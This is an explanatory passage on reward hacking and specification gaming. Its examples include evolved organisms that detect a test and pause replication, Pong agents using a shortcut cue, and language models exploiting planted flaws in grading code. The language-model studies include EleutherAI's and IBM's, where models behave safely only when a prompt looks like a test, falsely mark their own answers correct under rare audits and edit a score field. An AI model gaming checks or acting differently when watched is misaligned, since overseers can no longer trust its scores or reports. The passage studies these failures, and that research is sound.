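Algorithms may already be exploiting some of the flaws that nobody has found. Researchers usually notice an exploit because something looks wrong. Feldt grew suspicious because his problem was supposed to be hard and the solutions came too quickly. In another anecdote, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The researchers looked more closely and found that food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to reverse its last decision. If the networks had been of ordinary size, their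 high scores would have looked like evidence that they had learned to tell food from poison.

An exploit can also defeat the check meant to catch it. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested every mutant separately and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose again. The organisms had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop replicating in response. After he changed the inputs to match normal conditions, the organisms only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test by luck. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object won a person's approval by hovering between the object and the camera, where it seemed to be holding the object.

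The best-documented shortcut in an Atari game gave no warning of this kind. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the game moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, so the height of that paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes how trained agents learned to rely on the opponent's paddle to return the ball. The agents score well and their play looks normal. This is a milder case than the Q\*bert bug because the agents win by the intended means, returning the ball, although they rely on a cue the designers didn't intend.

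Importance maps, a standard tool for inspecting networks, did not reveal the shortcut. They mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, and for Pong agents they highlight the ball and both paddles. They do not show how the agent uses those areas, so a viewer would conclude that the agent was watching everything that mattered and miss the shortcut.

Delfosse and colleagues exposed the habit by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game ran, since they had no access to the source code. In one version, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This makes the game no harder, because the opponent doesn't need to move then, but agents that had mastered Pong played worse.

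This fits another of Turner's arguments, that training for reward also trains for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, rewarding an agent for reaching the goal equally rewards it for reaching red things. In Pong, following the paddle and following the ball earned much the same reward, so the two were indistinguishable in the unaltered game.

The team then built more than 224 variations of 33 games and tested agents on a selection. Volunteers practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for 15 more. Their scores on the altered version were clearly higher in 13 of 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. IMPALA, which coped best of the six standard deep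 learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

These drops don't fully support Delfosse and colleagues' conclusion that agents everywhere rely on shortcuts. A drop shows that the agent depended on something that changed, but not that it had found a shortcut. Neural networks can fail on any unfamiliar picture, and some of the changes were cosmetic, such as new colours, or shields in Space Invaders that had moved by one to three pixels. The Pong result is stronger evidence because the researchers suspected a particular cue and altered exactly that. To find such a shortcut, researchers have to guess it first, or change many things one at a time and see which ones lower the score.

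### Ten more runs of the same method

Even if people noticed every exploit an algorithm found, running it repeatedly might never reveal some others, because all its runs share the same limitations.

Suppose a tester trains DQN ten times on the two-room game with reward clipping, and all ten agents ring the bell. In case this was bad luck, the tester trains ten more with new seeds, and they ring the bell too. More seeds won't change the result, because clipping makes the lever worth less than the bell.

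The tester then runs canonical ES once, with rewards at full size. Some of its first 798 variants will probably press one button for the whole game. If 50 of them happen to hold right, they become the 50 variants the algorithm keeps, and the next policy moves towards the lever. In that case, one run of canonical ES finds the exploit that 20 runs of DQN missed.

In practice, a tester wouldn't know in advance which methods can't find a flaw. Suppose each method has an even chance of being unable to find a particular flaw, and a method that can find it does so in a third of its runs. After ten misses, the chance that the method can find the flaw is 1.7 per cent, and ten more runs would have about the same chance of finding it. A single run of a different method would have a 17 per cent chance (one half times one third), ten times as high.

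The same assumptions determine how much a failure to find the exploit should reassure the tester. Suppose that before training, the tester thinks the flaw is as likely to exist as not.

| Runs, all without a find | Chance that the flaw exists |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10 runs of one method | 34% |
| 100 runs of one method | 33% |
| 5 runs of each of two methods | 24% |
| 2 runs of each of five methods | 16% |
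| 1 run of each of ten methods | 14% |

With one method, the chance never falls below a third, because the method may be unable to find the flaw no matter how often it runs. The discovery formula's confidence limits for a series of misses therefore apply only to the method that produced those misses.

The table overstates the benefit of using many methods, because it treats their blind spots as unrelated. The algorithms in Delfosse's study differ in how they learn, but the standard ones all learned from the same kind of screen images and the same number of frames, and most used the same network design. All of them did worse on the altered games. Agents that instead received a list of the objects on the screen and chose actions with decision trees held up better. Their performance fell by about 20 per cent overall, though changes to a game's rules still hurt them badly in some cases. Swapping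 DQN for PPO may therefore make less difference than it seems to. With EA's hockey agents, by contrast, changing only the reward brought out strategies that 20 ordinary runs had missed.

### Does a more capable agent find more?

If agents miss exploits because they search too little, more capable agents should find more of them. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues tested this on agents whose reward differed from what the designers wanted. They made the agents more capable by enlarging their networks, giving them finer control over their actions, reducing the noise in their observations, and training them longer. The more capable agents often scored higher on the reward they were trained on and lower on what the designers wanted.

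In some cases the agents crossed a threshold beyond which their behavior changed qualitatively, and the true reward fell sharply. A tester who sees no exploit in a small agent and none in a slightly larger one therefore can't safely assume that the next size up won't find one.

An exploit can seem to appear suddenly during training even if the agent's use of it grows steadily. Suppose an agent uses an exploit in one game out of 10,000 and each update doubles the odds. After six updates it uses the exploit in 0.6 per cent of games, and someone who watched 30 games would have about a one in six chance of seeing it. After 14 updates it uses the exploit in 62 per cent. The real cases in Q\*bert and hide-and-seek also needed long training, although those agents may not have come across the exploit earlier.

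More capable agents don't always exploit more flaws, however, because they can also score more by playing the game as intended. The version of Go-Explore with knowledge of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, did not use the treasure room curse in its best games. By contrast, Pan's agents behaved worse as they improved because their flawed reward function still rewarded the wrong behaviour. When playing as intended earns more reward than exploiting a flaw, a stronger agent may stop using the exploit or never start.

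### Planted exploits in language models

Language models can also be trained by reinforcement learning, with a program that checks each answer and returns a reward. Researchers can plant flaws in this program and, because they know what they planted, count how many the model misses.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a test of this kind. The test uses about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, each with a faulty checker that the exploit can fool. A secure checker grades the same answers, and the difference between the two rewards measures cheating. Some exploits only require the right phrase in a comment. A harder one requires code that alters the test inputs, which the checker also uses to compute the expected answers. Every problem description contains a hint, which the team tried to disguise as a specification, a log or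 an error message.

The team trained models from the Qwen 3 family, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion weights, and varied the training in many ways. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the two checkers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and some of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the weak checker missed. The models learned to cheat readily only when instructed to look for exploits.

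Lack of ability was only part of the reason. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI trained models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3, with 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 billion, each found about 35 per cent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent, while Qwen exploited less than 5 per cent. A model can therefore leave alone a flaw it is able to find, as Turner's argument would suggest. The models learned by copying examples, not by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-OSS would learn to cheat faster from reward.

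IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports a very different result from a study presented at a 2026 conference. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen built four "vulnerability games", each with a planted loophole:

- The model received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles, and it learned to behave safely only when the style suggested a test.
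- The model marked its own answers, and when audits were rare it learned to claim that they were correct whether or not they were.
- The reward for a summary counted the words and phrases it shared with a reference text, and the models learned to raise the overlap at the expense of clarity.
- The model submitted its code in a file that also contained a field for the score, and it learned to change the score.

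Nearly all of the models learned to cheat without being told to, but how quickly they learned depended on the loophole. In the writing-style and self-marking games, a model first had to cheat by chance before training could reinforce it. Copying words into a summary earned reward from the start, so models didn't need to discover it by luck. The team also found that cheating became more common as the models grew more capable, as Pan and colleagues had found four years earlier.

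The loopholes probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, but they can't explain all of it, because the studies also used different models and training. A model that grades its own work will sometimes mistakenly mark a wrong answer as right, and that is already the exploit. In EleutherAI's problems, even a trivial exploit may need a phrase that the model would never write by accident. There are about 209 billion strings of eight letters, so a model that doesn't use the hint will not guess the right one by chance. This fits what Lyu and colleagues found with automated judges.

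Chen's team found that models that had learned one exploit tended to discover others more quickly, and that training a model on a cheating model's answers made it more likely to cheat. So when a newly trained model misses an exploit, that is only weak evidence that a model that has already learned to cheat elsewhere would miss it too, even if both have the same size and training budget.
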